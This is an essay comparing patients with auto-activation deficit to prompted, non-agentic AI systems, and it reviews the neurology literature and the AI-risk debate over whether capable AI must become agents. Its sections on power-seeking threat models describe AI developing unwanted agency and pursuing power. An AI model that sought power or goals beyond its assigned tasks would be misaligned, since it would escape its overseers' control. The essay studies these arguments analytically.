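# Patients who act only when prompted as a model for non-agentic AI

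## The comparison and the distinctions it needs

Auto-activation deficit is a neurological syndrome in which people largely stop acting and thinking on their own initiative but still respond to outside prompting. It typically follows damage to the basal ganglia, groups of nerve cells beneath the cortex, on both sides of the brain. Patients can answer questions and carry out tasks well when somebody asks. When left alone, they may sit for hours, and some say afterwards that nothing went through their minds. The syndrome is also known in the medical literature as athymhormia, psychic akinesia, loss of psychic self-activation and reversible inertia.

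Like these patients, some AI systems do competent work when prompted and nothing in between. In a 2005 exchange, the patients were used to support a prediction that the first useful general AI would lack drive. The comparison bears on the common claim in AI safety that sufficiently capable systems must become agents that act on their own.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes had damaged part of his basal ganglia on both sides. In consultations he sat motionless and silent until the neurologist asked the first question, then answered briefly and to the point. When asked what he had been thinking about while he waited, he always replied that he had been thinking of nothing. In more than seven years of follow-up, he never started the conversation.

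From the outside, a chat model behaves much like these patients. In a conversation, it does nothing until the user sends a message, then answers fluently and stops. *Empty mind* (Baars, 2002) quotes the neurologists Laplane and Dubois, who used a machine metaphor for the patients. They said the patients' minds are "on stand-by" when the patients are alone and recover almost all their capabilities in company.

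### The argument

Put in steps, the argument from the patients to AI runs as follows.

1. People with auto-activation deficit are intelligent.
2. They do not direct themselves.
3. So intelligence does not require self-direction.
4. So a capable AI need not become a self-directed agent.

"Intelligent" here means that a person does well on tasks set by an examiner. The professor had high general intellectual functioning, normal concentration and intact memory. But he did very badly on one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people must work out a sorting rule from being told whether each attempt was right or wrong. He had not found the first rule after 50 attempts. Other patients have wider trouble with planning and switching between rules, which neurologists call a dysexecutive syndrome, and a few show no cognitive loss. The premise that these patients are intelligent therefore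 fits some better than others.

The premise should be that these patients have almost no self-direction, rather than none. The professor, for example, still did some of his teaching as a routine and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. He told his doctors that he had to force himself out of bed and that he ate only on principle.

The conclusion about intelligence is a claim about what is possible, so one clear case would establish it. The conclusion about AI goes further, because it applies a finding about injured brains to machines and is used to counter a forecast about what capable systems will become. How well it counters that forecast depends on what "must" means in the forecast and on what counts as self-direction.

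### Dissociation and the frontal loops

The inference from these patients to intelligence in general relies on a dissociation, a kind of evidence neurologists often use. In a dissociation, damage removes one ability and leaves another intact, which researchers take as evidence that the two are separable. A single dissociation is not conclusive, because the lost ability may just have been easier to damage. The evidence is stronger when another patient shows the reverse pattern.

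Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, point to such a pair in the earlier literature. One patient, with damage low in the globus pallidus, had the behavioural disorder without any dysexecutive syndrome. Another, with damage higher in the same structure, had a dysexecutive syndrome but no loss of self-activation. Their own patient, a 26-year-old man whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose, had both problems. Between 15 and 36 months after the injury, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 percent, while his planning and memory barely changed.

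The anatomy gives some reason to expect this. The basal ganglia include the striatum and the globus pallidus. The professor's strokes were in the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum. Signals travel from a region of frontal cortex to the striatum, then to the globus pallidus, then to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and back to the frontal region where they began. Anatomists describe five such loops running side by side. Two control movements of the body and the eyes. The other three serve frontal regions involved in planning, restraint and motivation.

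Habib attributes auto-activation deficit to damage in the motivational loop, which starts and ends in the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner face of the frontal lobe. The striatal part of this loop also receives signals from the amygdala, which attaches emotional value to what a person perceives, and from the hippocampus, which compares the present with past experience. He proposes that the loop turns the felt value of something into a drive to act. If he is right, damage at any stage of the loop should produce the same syndrome, as long as it affects both sides of the brain. He supports this prediction with patients who had damage to the caudate nucleus on one side and the pallidum on the other. Laplane favoured the explanation that the injury leaves the whole frontal cortex underactivated.

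In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) make a distinction that matters for the comparison with AI, between people who cannot self-start and people who have difficulty working out a plan of action. Both groups look passive, but Levy and Dubois link the planning problem to a different part of the frontal cortex and the regions connected with it.

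### Four parts of acting on one's own

"Self-direction" thus covers more than one ability. It helps to split it into four, and making dinner is a convenient example.

| Part | What it is | In making dinner | A cue that could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Beginning without a cue | Getting up at six and going to the kitchen | An alarm set for six |
| Continuing | Keeping on without further cues | Moving from the onions to the rice | Someone who says "go on" at every pause |
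| Choosing subgoals | Picking the intermediate steps | Finding no rice and boiling potatoes | A recipe that covers the missing rice |
| Having ends | Having aims that nobody supplied | Wanting to eat, or to please a guest | A request to feed four people |

From here on, a self-directed agent is one that does all four. A cue is anything external that triggers a response, such as a question, an order, a ringing phone, a prompt or a timer.

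A cue may replace one part of acting and leave the rest to the person. An alarm can get a cook into the kitchen, but it doesn't help if the rice is missing. A request for dinner supplies both the start and the aim. After that request, one cook may work for two hours without further prompting, while another chops the onions and stops. Both cook only when asked, but the second needs someone there to prompt them all evening.

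Brain injuries can impair some of these parts and spare others. Ali-Chérif and colleagues, whom Habib quotes, described patients who failed at both starting and continuing. They performed an activity correctly while it lasted, but tended to stop unless somebody kept them going. The young man in the report by Riveros and colleagues regained much of his ability to start. Three years after his injury, he chose films and went shopping unprompted, but he still depended on other people to plan anything complex. A review of a broader group, *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (2020), describes people who know what they want and talk about their plans but lack the drive to begin.

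Habib notes that outside stimulation sometimes fails to produce the right behaviour, so the contrast between self-started and prompted action is less clear than the early descriptions suggested.

Having ends is the hardest of the four to observe. The professor, for example, had no appetite but ate on principle. It is difficult to tell from the outside whether that counts as an aim of his own or as the remains of an old habit.

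### Oracles, tools and language models

People who wanted the benefits of capable AI without building agents have proposed two designs. An oracle AI is a system whose only output is answers to questions. A tool AI calculates and recommends, while people decide and act. Both definitions restrict what the system does to the world but don't specify how it works internally. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that even a system that only predicts or informs might do better by planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

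A language model is a network trained to continue text. In the prompted form considered here, it produces output only when software gives it an input. That software can be a plain chat window or a scaffold, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly, feeds results back to it, and gives it tools such as a web browser. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that language models are not particularly agentic on their own but can form part of larger systems that are. A person states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding system carries out the plan and revises it as feedback comes in. In the table's terms, the person supplies the start and the end, the scaffold keeps the work going, and the model chooses the subgoals.

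So whether a system directs itself can depend on where one draws its boundary. Carlsmith gives the example of an automated chief executive built from four separate programs. One generates plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system is trying to run the company profitably, even though none of the four programs is.

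The word "agent" needs the same care, because many writers on AI risk use it for something weaker than a self-directed agent. Tarsney uses it to mean, roughly, a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Carlsmith uses "agentic planning" to mean making and executing plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. Neither definition requires a system to start acting without a cue. Carlsmith says that a system may plan when given a task and have no objectives otherwise, and that a system which can only answer questions may qualify. By his standard, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is an agentic planner, though it plays only when somebody sets up a game. A program that writes a business plan on request does not count as one if it is not choosing its words to bring anything about.

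Baars repeats the case of one patient, a businessman who did almost nothing all day but could play bridge at a high level when other people prompted him. He surely made plans in pursuit of an objective during the game, so he would count as an agentic planner while he played, but never as a self-directed agent.

### Three readings of "must"

The claim that capable systems must become agents has at least three readings, and different evidence counts against each.

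On the conceptual reading, capable systems will be agents because agency is part of what intelligence is. This is the strongest of the three claims and the easiest to refute, since a single example of something plainly intelligent that does not direct itself would be enough. Its defenders can instead make the narrower claim that only one kind of ability involves agency, the ability to reach a distant result in an unpredictable world, because that ability largely consists in returning to the goal after every setback. A counterexample to this claim would have to complete long, unpredictable tasks without directing itself, so a patient who only gives good answers at the bedside would not qualify.

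On the training reading, AI systems become agents because of how developers train them, whether or not anyone wants agents. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. The most efficient way to build a system that learns new tasks quickly might be to train an agent first and adapt it afterwards. Or a system trained for a task that doesn't seem to involve agency, such as predicting text, might develop internal planning because planning helps. Evidence against this reading has to come from trained systems. According to *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), it would show that companies trying to make non-agentic AI have no trouble doing so and that training never produces an agent unexpectedly.

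On the selection reading, other kinds of capable AI are possible, but people will build and deploy agents because agents are more useful. Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that a sufficiently capable system has to be an agent, but likely that people will choose to make increasingly agentic ones, since systems that carry out complex plans can replace human labour. Carlsmith also puts the most weight on usefulness. Evidence about demand, cost and law could count against this claim, but showing that a capable non-agent can exist would not, because the claim is about which systems people will want. Carlsmith lists some considerations against it: tasks such as translation do not seem to need agentic planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and fear of the risks may steer developers away from agents. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff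 who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

The training and selection readings overlap. Carlsmith compares the situation to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood happens to be flammable. Buyers don't want a fire hazard, but they get flammable tables. Agency could spread in the same way, as an unwanted property of the cheapest product.

Another argument, from coherence, doesn't fit neatly into any of the readings. It holds that a system with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards, so it has some reason to make itself more consistent and would drift towards the single-minded pursuit of a goal. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it reliably has this effect. She imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges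 and pears is unstable and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

Grace also doubts that these arguments all concern the same property. Buyers might be content with a household robot that runs on a very large number of if-then rules and reliably tidies the house. Such a robot would be goal-directed in a sense, but it would not look for new ways to tidy houses, and nothing in it would push it to become more of an agent.

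## 1922 to 1998: neurologists describe people who act or speak only when prompted

The patients behind the argument entered the neurological literature in the 1980s, mainly through French case reports. One name for their condition, "athymhormia", dates from 1922, when the French psychiatrists Maurice Dide and Paul Guiraud coined it for a different group of patients. These were withdrawn, inactive people with the illness that Emil Kraepelin had called dementia praecox and Eugen Bleuler was renaming schizophrenia. Dide and Guiraud thought "dementia" was the wrong word, and they distrusted a view of schizophrenia that owed much to psychoanalysis. They used "athymhormia" for the inertia that they saw as the core of the illness. The word combines the Greek *thumos* (mood or feeling) and *hormē* (impulse, or a rush forward) with a prefix meaning "without".

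Dide and Guiraud thought the illness began when the instincts that drive mental life faded, and that this loss led to delusions and hallucinations. They proposed a location in groups of cells deep in the brain, including the caudate nucleus and the putamen, the two main parts of the striatum. Habib, in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, admires this intuition as close to modern anatomy. But their patients could not have supported an argument about intelligence, because people with delusions and hallucinations have lost more than their initiative. Such an argument would require evidence from people who had become inert but were otherwise well.

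### The case reports

In 1981 a Paris group led by the neurologist Dominique Laplane described a patient with brain damage from a wasp sting. The patient had no muscle weakness but had stopped doing anything, and reported a mental emptiness that caused no particular distress. The patient's intellectual abilities were surprisingly intact. A year later the group reported a second patient, poisoned by carbon monoxide, who was completely inactive when left alone but acted properly on command. *Pure Psychic Akinesia with Bilateral Lesions of the Basal Ganglia*, which the group published in English in 1984, described three patients. "Akinesia" usually means an absence of movement, but the group applied the word to the mind.

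Laplane's group did not yet have magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and computed tomography, an older X-ray technique, gave a blurred view of structures this deep. They could only suspect damage to the globus pallidus in the first patient, but the second patient's scan showed it more convincingly, on both sides. They proposed that the basal ganglia help to start both movement and thought, and that when this "auto-activation system" fails, both stop unless someone else starts them.

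Both of these patients also had compulsions. One felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients in 1989, some of whom also had compulsive routines, a few of them highly elaborate. Habib considers these routines inessential to the diagnosis, but they slightly complicate the claim that the patients do not direct themselves. Nobody prompts the counting, so some activity starts without a cue even in people who say their minds are empty. But the counting seems to serve no further aim, so it is weak evidence of self-direction.

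In Marseille, Ali-Chérif and colleagues added three cases in 1984, all caused by carbon monoxide. The youngest patient was a woman of 19 who lived in a small village in Corsica. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the central square to rest before going home. She did not move all day and was still there after sunset. Another time, she lay down under an umbrella on a beach and stayed where she was when the shade moved. Her parents found her hours later with severe sunburn.

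The sunburn shows that not every external stimulus prompts these patients to act. Hours of hot sun did not prompt this woman, although an order or a request did. Hunger did not prompt a retired police officer of 64, one of two patients whom Habib and his colleague Michel Poncet described in 1988. He did not ask for food even after more than 24 hours without eating. When somebody gave him a meal, he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as the ones he used to enjoy.

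The police officer had changed within two or three weeks. He moved little, his face showed almost no expression, and he walked somewhat like a person with Parkinson's disease. He made no plans and showed no concern about his own condition or his relatives. Whenever his doctors asked what he was thinking, he reported no thoughts. Computed tomography looked normal for his age. Only MRI revealed many tiny strokes in the basal ganglia on both sides, so a few years earlier his doctors might have found no physical cause.

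Habib and Poncet's other patient was the university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. He had been energetic and had also loved gardening, reading and fine cooking. All of this changed within a few weeks, and he went to the doctors about a "decrease in interest". He said he had no "go". He seemed unaware that his long silences in the consulting room were odd. The examiner asked about them, and whether there was something he wanted to say but could not. The professor always answered that there was no idea, no question, "no thought at all". In years of follow-up he never complained of anything and never seemed bored or anxious.

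Habib argues that a man like this is not depressed, though that would be the obvious diagnosis. Depressed people feel sad and tend to dwell on the same dark thoughts. Neither of his patients reported sadness, and both said they had no thoughts to dwell on.

It is harder to decide how far to trust a report of an empty mind. The professor gave his in answer to a question, after his silence had ended. He always gave the shortest adequate answer, so he might have said "nothing" when he meant "nothing much". He is unlikely to have forgotten his thoughts, because his memory was intact. Other patients in Paris and Marseille also gave similar reports. Still, family members and doctors could see the inactivity for themselves, while the evidence for mental emptiness consists of what patients say. Later researchers looked for less direct evidence, including the patients' dreams.

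### The comparison with robots

*Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) described two people whose strokes had damaged the thalamus on both sides. They had trouble moving their eyes up and down, but no significant difficulty with other movements and no impairment on formal psychological tests. Both had been physically and emotionally active before their strokes, but afterwards they were indifferent and inert, and seemed to have lost even the need for mental activity. The inertia lifted when another person stimulated them repeatedly. The researchers thought that a "need for constant external programming" and a lack of emotional response made the patients resemble robots.

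This remark describes patients by comparing them to a machine. The 2005 exchange used patients to predict what a machine would be like, which requires much more justification. Similar outward behaviour is enough for a description, but a prediction needs some reason to think that whatever separates ability from drive in an injured brain would also separate them in a computer.

"Programming" may also be too strong a word. An industrial robot's program specifies each movement, and the robot can do nothing useful without it. The two patients needed another person to keep stimulating them, but the report does not suggest that anyone had to spell out the steps. They had kept their lifelong skills. "Prompting" describes what they needed more accurately, and it also fits the professor, who gave apt answers that nobody had written for him.

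The comparison was based on emotion as well as inertia. Ali-Chérif's group had noticed the same emotional flatness and said that relatives regularly remarked on it. Habib's account implies that prompting should bring back movement and thought but not emotional expression. He adds that patients may still feel emotions they no longer show. If he is right, a patient who has been prompted into a lively conversation has recovered most of what an examiner can test but may still look indifferent.

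### When activity stops again

These people had trouble continuing an activity as well as starting one, which made them much more disabled than if they had needed a cue only to begin. Ali-Chérif and colleagues saw this in their patients, and the two thalamic patients also needed repeated stimulation. A later patient, a 58-year-old travelling salesman with small strokes in both thalami, had the same problem. Every morning hospital staff had to encourage him to get up and dress. Once dressed, he went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. When other people got him to start an activity, he stopped as soon as they stopped encouraging him.

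The businessman who played bridge at a high level is a good example of intelligence without initiative. His play shows that he could choose well. But bridge supplies a new cue every few seconds, each time another player puts down a card, so his play reveals little about whether he could have worked alone for an hour on a task without such cues. The professor's teaching is more ambiguous. A lecturer has to keep talking, but he said he taught only as a routine, and a timetable and a room full of students may have prompted him to keep going.

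Studies have measured how hard people with frontal cortex damage find it to keep going with a task. In *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, Shallice and Cipolotti review one in which 55 patients counted a long series of slow tones. Patients with damage to the inner face of the frontal lobes made errors 13 percent of the time, against 1.6 percent for healthy people. Patients with damage to the outer side of the left frontal lobe also had trouble, but those with damage to the outer side of the right did not.

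The neuropsychologist Donald Stuss and his colleagues explain results like these by a process they call energisation, which starts a response and sustains it. On their account, a plan of action loses strength over several seconds after a person selects it, so something has to keep boosting it. People in whom this boost is weak have trouble with dull tasks that have long gaps. They should also respond slowly to an ordinary signal, as they did in one reaction-time task. Patients with damage high on the inner face of the frontal lobes averaged 821 milliseconds, compared with 607 for healthy people and between 533 and 643 for three other groups of frontal patients.

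These people had damage to the cortex, and probably few of them were as inert as the woman on the bench. But the damage was close to the part of the cortex where Habib's motivational loop begins and ends, so they plausibly had a milder version of the same problem. If so, responding to a cue and acting without one are less separate than the case reports suggest. A cue helps a great deal, but the person still has to make some of the effort to start, and more of it the longer the task goes on.

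### How intact the intelligence was

Most of the case reports describe the patients' intellect as preserved. The best-known reason to examine what this means is the professor's result on the Wisconsin card sorting test. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their figures, and the rule is to sort them by one of these features. Once the person has sorted correctly for a while, the examiner changes the rule without warning.

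People with frontal damage typically have trouble after the rule changes, because they keep sorting by the old one. The professor did not find even the first rule, so his difficulty was with discovering a rule, which Shallice and Cipolotti list as a separate component of the test. To discover the rule, a person has to think of a possibility, try it, and drop it if the examiner says "wrong". The examiner's verdicts are cues, but they don't indicate what to try next.

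The professor's reasoning may have been worse than his other scores implied. Shallice and Cipolotti cite some support for this, which is that a decline in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, can explain why people with frontal damage fail the card test. Alternatively, the test may require initiative, so a man who had few ideas of his own would fail it however well he could reason about ideas other people gave him. One patient's score is not enough to decide between these interpretations. If the second is right, some of what people ordinarily call intelligence, such as coming up with hypotheses, depends on self-started thought, so intelligence and self-started thought are not fully separable.

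Like the professor, the police officer had mixed results. He was moderately impaired on the card test and on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour, but his other results were within normal limits. Laplane and colleagues reported that their eight patients had preserved intellectual function but also a syndrome like that of frontal lobe damage. In the seven whose brains they scanned for energy use, the front of the cortex was less active than the rest. A scan of the police officer's brain, by contrast, showed reduced blood flow in the basal ganglia and no significant change in the cortex.

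*Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who lost self-activation after strokes in both thalami and the right putamen. The patient also had trouble with planning and control, and confabulated, which means producing false memories without intending to deceive. De Witte and colleagues call this combination exceptional, so the case is a poor guide to the typical patient, but it shows that damage confined to these deep structures can disturb thinking as well as drive.

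The travelling salesman is better evidence for the argument. At first he had problems with memory and abstract reasoning, which disappeared over the following year, but his inertia did not change. If poor reasoning had caused his inactivity, he should have become more active as his reasoning recovered.

Together, these cases support a limited version of the premise. Some people with almost no initiative can remember, calculate, converse and reason about a problem that someone gives them. There is much less evidence that they can do tasks in which they have to work out what to try.

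Habib notes that prompting does not always work. In a series of 25 people with strokes in the caudate nucleus, three had what the researchers called psychic akinesia, which they defined to include a loss of response to outside stimuli. Laplane's group had used almost the same name for patients who recovered when someone prompted them. Habib thinks these three may differ from the milder patients in the series only in degree.

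### How often the damage has this effect

Bhatia and Marsden (1994), in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, analysed 240 published cases of damage to the caudate nucleus, the putamen or the globus pallidus. The most common behavioural disturbance was abulia, which they defined as apathy with a loss of initiative, spontaneous thought and emotional response. Abulia is close to auto-activation deficit. It affected only 13 percent of the patients, or about 31 people, whereas 36 percent had dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily and twist the body.

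Abulia appeared in 28 percent of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus, where the professor and the police officer had their strokes, but in only 10 percent of those with damage to the putamen or globus pallidus. The patients in Paris and Marseille who first drew attention to the syndrome had damage to the globus pallidus, so they were unusual even among people with similar injuries.

These percentages describe published cases, which tend to be striking ones. A neurologist is more likely to write a report about a young woman who sits on a bench until after dark than about a patient who becomes a little quieter after a stroke. Neurologists also tend to report patients whose intellect is spared, because the contrast between their ability and their inactivity is interesting. The published cases may therefore make ability and drive look more separate than they usually are.

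Habib thinks that doctors who look specifically for disorders of motivation would probably find them much more often than the number of publications suggests. He thinks the likely reason is that pure cases are the exception, since most patients who lose their drive also have trouble with memory or attention, and many have dementia. He also cites a survey in which fewer than half of the British neurologists and psychiatrists surveyed believed that disorders of drive were distinct from depression. The series of 25 caudate strokes fits his view, since 15 of the patients had abulia. But its researchers defined abulia more broadly than Bhatia and Marsden did, including fatigue and slow answers. Some patients in the series also had damage on only one side, and Habib suspects that the effect in such people may soon pass.

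The argument about intelligence needs only one clear case, so it matters little whether the syndrome follows one injury in four or one in ten. The bias towards striking reports is a more serious problem if it has led authors to overlook deficits in their best cases, and the card sorting results suggest that thorough testing tends to find some deficits.

### Dynamic aphasia

A related disorder, dynamic aphasia, affects speech in particular. *A Brief Executive Language Screen for Frontal Aphasia* reports that people with the disorder can name things, repeat what they hear, read and understand, but rarely start a conversation or use language spontaneously to express a thought. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who first described the disorder, had two patients who could answer questions but could not tell a story. He attributed this to a loss of "verbal initiative". *The Pavlovian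 interpretation of speech and aphasia* connects this loss with the abulia that often follows damage to the underside of the frontal lobes. One of Luria's patients had damage there.

Shallice and Cipolotti locate the fault using a model by the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, in which a speaker first works out what to say, then finds the words and grammar for it, and then pronounces it. People with dynamic aphasia say very little, but what they say is usually correct. They therefore seem able to do the last two steps, and the fault seems to be in the first. One patient, known as ROH, had 30 seconds to describe his last holiday and said only "I'm".

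In 1998 Robinson, Blair and Cipolotti published a study of a woman known as ANG, who had damage low in the left frontal lobe. They gave her several tasks that all required her to produce a sentence but differed in how many possible sentences were acceptable.

| Task | Example | ANG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a simple scene | A girl ice skating | 34 of 34 |
| Make a sentence containing a proper name | Hitler | 26 of 28 |
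| Make a sentence containing a common noun | Sea | 14 of 28 |
| Make a sentence about an object in a picture | A telephone | 0 of 6 |

Given the word "Hitler", ANG produced a long, grammatical sentence about wicked people who should never have been born, but for "sea" she said "no idea". A picture of a girl skating usually suggests one obvious description, and a notorious name brings one thing to mind first. The word "telephone" could appear in many sentences, and none of them stands out. Robinson and her co-authors concluded that ANG could not choose when several responses competed.

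ANG had a cue in every one of these tasks, so the presence of a cue cannot explain the difference between a perfect score and zero. A prompt can get a person started, and it can also narrow down what they should do. Many bedside questions do both. "What year is it?", for example, has only one right answer, and a patient can answer a string of such questions well while choosing very little. This may partly explain why the professor could be so apt in conversation yet fail to find a sorting rule, though nobody tested him the way Robinson's group tested ANG.

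The scores come from one woman, and the task she failed completely had only six items, but other researchers have found the same contrast. *Developmental Dynamic Dysphasia* describes a man with a developmental form of the disorder who was asked to supply the last word of sentences. He completed 17 of 20 sentences that allowed few endings, such as "bicycles have two …", and 5 of 20 that allowed many, such as "It is good to be …". His errors on the open sentences were all silences, though he had unlimited time. Shallice and Cipolotti also report that 12 patients with damage in the same region as ANG had more trouble than 35 other frontal patients in building a sentence around a common word. The two groups did not differ in this way with rare words, which suggest fewer sentences.

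The difficulty can be limited to language. In *A failure of high level verbal response selection in progressive dynamic aphasia*, Robinson, Shallice and Cipolotti describe a patient, CH, who had the same pattern as ANG but could invent designs and gestures normally. CH also scored in the high average range on a demanding test of visual reasoning, so anyone who judged CH's intelligence by how much CH said would have badly underestimated it.

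Robinson (2006), in *The contribution of the frontal lobes to propositional language*, compared ANG and CH with a third patient, KAS, who had severe difficulty producing several connected sentences and was also poor at generating new non-verbal responses. Robinson argues that the mechanism for selecting among competing things to say failed in ANG and CH, while a separate mechanism for producing a continuous flow of new thought failed in KAS. KAS is therefore more similar than ANG to people with auto-activation deficit, whose difficulties also extend beyond speech and get worse without outside prompting.

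The two disorders can also follow damage to the same part of the brain. *A left basal ganglia case of dynamic aphasia* (2008) describes a man called OTM who spoke very little after a stroke in the left basal ganglia, though he could still name objects and repeat and understand speech. Like ANG, he could respond when a prompt strongly suggested one response but struggled when it allowed many. Damage to the basal ganglia can therefore disrupt the choice of what to say as well as the drive to speak.

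More recently, Levy, Greicius and colleagues (2025), in *Role for Left Dorsomedial Prefrontal Cortex*, examined the records of 307 people who had had tissue surgically removed from the left side of the brain. They looked for patients whose spontaneous speech was much worse than the rest of their language and who had no difficulty controlling the movements of speech. Half of the 18 patients with surgery in one region high on the inner face of the frontal lobe had this problem, compared with about 3 percent of the other 289. The study did not link this problem to the lower frontal region damaged in ANG. The language tests were too brief to show whether the patients were failing to choose among responses or failing to start and sustain one.

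They could tell that the patients wanted to speak. One patient, Edwin Ko, was a professional linguist who became a co-author of the study. Two days after his operation, he described simple pictures in complete sentences and repeated almost everything correctly. He thought he was answering the nurses' standard questions perfectly, and noticed a problem only when a doctor asked him to describe what a linguist does. His doctoral adviser remembered that he answered yes-or-no questions very well but open ones unreliably. He had largely recovered within a month.

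Ko and the professor both answered simple questions well and said little else, which could have made their conditions look the same. But they gave opposite answers when asked whether they had something to say and couldn't put it into words. When Ko fell silent while trying to recall his surgery, the examiner asked whether he was remembering something and finding it hard to get the words. He said yes, and laughed. The professor's neurologist asked him for seven years whether there was something he wanted to say but could not, and he always said there was nothing.

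## 2005: a prediction that the first useful general AI would lack drive, and the reply

In March 2005, a member of extropy-chat, a mailing list for people who expected technology to transform human life, suggested that an AI designed as a "pure epistemic engine" would be unlikely to turn against its owners. He meant a machine that forms beliefs about the world, "like a cortex without much else". A week later, on 29 March, Rafal Smigrodzki (2005) returned to this idea in *The athymhormic AI* and brought the patients into the discussion. He argued that the human brain has complex circuitry for producing motives and goals. If drive needs its own machinery, engineers who build only the thinking part should not get drive as a by-product.

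Smigrodzki had since found Habib's 2004 paper and pasted its abstract below his message. The paper proposes that motivation is a separate brain function, and Smigrodzki took the patients as examples of what remains when that function fails. He wrote that they lose even the motivation to eat but have "essentially normal intelligence if prodded verbally". He expected the first useful general AI to be "athymhormic, at least mildly so, rather than Friendly", and asked Eliezer Yudkowsky for his opinion. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that wants what is good for people. Yudkowsky had explained in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000) that such an AI would not want to exploit loopholes in its rules.

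"Essentially normal" overstates the patients' abilities, given how the professor and the police officer did on the card sorting test. The patients are also an odd model for an engine that forms beliefs, because they report no thoughts when nobody is talking to them. A machine like them would not study the world tirelessly and without desires, because it would study nothing until somebody asked.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worked on making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky (2005) replied under the same title about two hours later. In a short message, he raised four objections to different claims.

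### Deciding what to think

Yudkowsky began with utilities, which are numbers that express how much a system prefers one outcome to another. He argued that thinking depends on them, because a mind has to decide what to think about, where to spend its computing power and what information is worth having. He did not know how to build an efficient estimator of real-world probabilities without a system that weighs expected utility. If he was right, any efficient estimator of this kind would need some preferences.

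A simple gamble shows why probabilities are not enough. Taking the gamble yields +10 or −10 at even odds, for an average of 0, and declining it also yields 0. Now suppose a test predicts the outcome correctly 80 percent of the time.

| Test result | How often | Average payoff from taking the gamble | Better choice | Average payoff from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Win" | 50% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 | Take it | 6 |
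| "Lose" | 50% | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 | Decline | 0 |

Someone who follows the test gets 6 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 3. Without the test the average is 0, so the value of information is 3. Buying the test at a price of 1 leaves an average gain of 2, while buying it at 4 leads to an average loss of 1.

The test's value depends on the stakes as well as its accuracy. If the gamble paid +1 or −1, the same test would be worth only 0.3. If it paid +10 or −1, the test would be worth nothing, because the gamble would still pay 1.2 on average after a "lose" result, so the result would never change the decision. A system with all the probabilities but none of the payoffs could not work out whether to run the test.

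The reasoning about the test also applies to thinking, such as ten minutes of calculation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) credits Russell and Wefald with extending the idea from the value of outside information to the value of the results of one's own computing. In their theory, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) adds the stopping rule, which is to act once no further computation has a positive value.

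No real system can follow this rule perfectly, because finding the best sequence of computations is itself a hard computation, and deciding how much effort to put into finding it would take still more. Rough methods can still help. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave AI agents an explicit step for deciding what work was worth doing. Across four benchmarks and three leading models, these agents did better in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that deciding what to think is part of thinking well.

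The objection supports only a small part of the conceptual reading of "must", on which agency is part of what intelligence is. The decisions on Yudkowsky's list concern which step to take next and whether to keep going. A system could make all of them well and still start only when cued and have only the aims that others gave it.

### Who supplies the payoff

The gamble can't be analysed without the figures +10 and −10, but the arithmetic is the same whoever's values they represent. A doctor who asks an AI to read a scan could tell it how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm. The AI could then use those figures to decide how long to examine the scan, whether or not it cared about the patient.

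The people who train a system can also supply the reward in advance. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had small language models write four chains of reasoning for each training question. They scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. They then trained each model on its chains that scored above average, and repeated the process for five rounds. On test questions, one model then used an average of 146 tokens, or word fragments, per answer. After a standard training method that rewarded only correct answers, the same model used 215 and was no more accurate.

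The trained model answers questions using habits of reasoning that training selected because they scored well, without working through the scoring formula. So a system can allocate its thinking sensibly, at least on short questions like these, when its trainers set the entire reward and based it only on the answer and its length.

Supplying the payoff has proved harder for the person asking the questions. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question showed its point value, and one limit on reasoning covered the whole exam, so a good strategy was to use that reasoning where it would earn the most points. The models barely did this. The correlation between a question's point value and the amount of reasoning a model used on it was 0.00 on the shortest exams and 0.11 on the longest.

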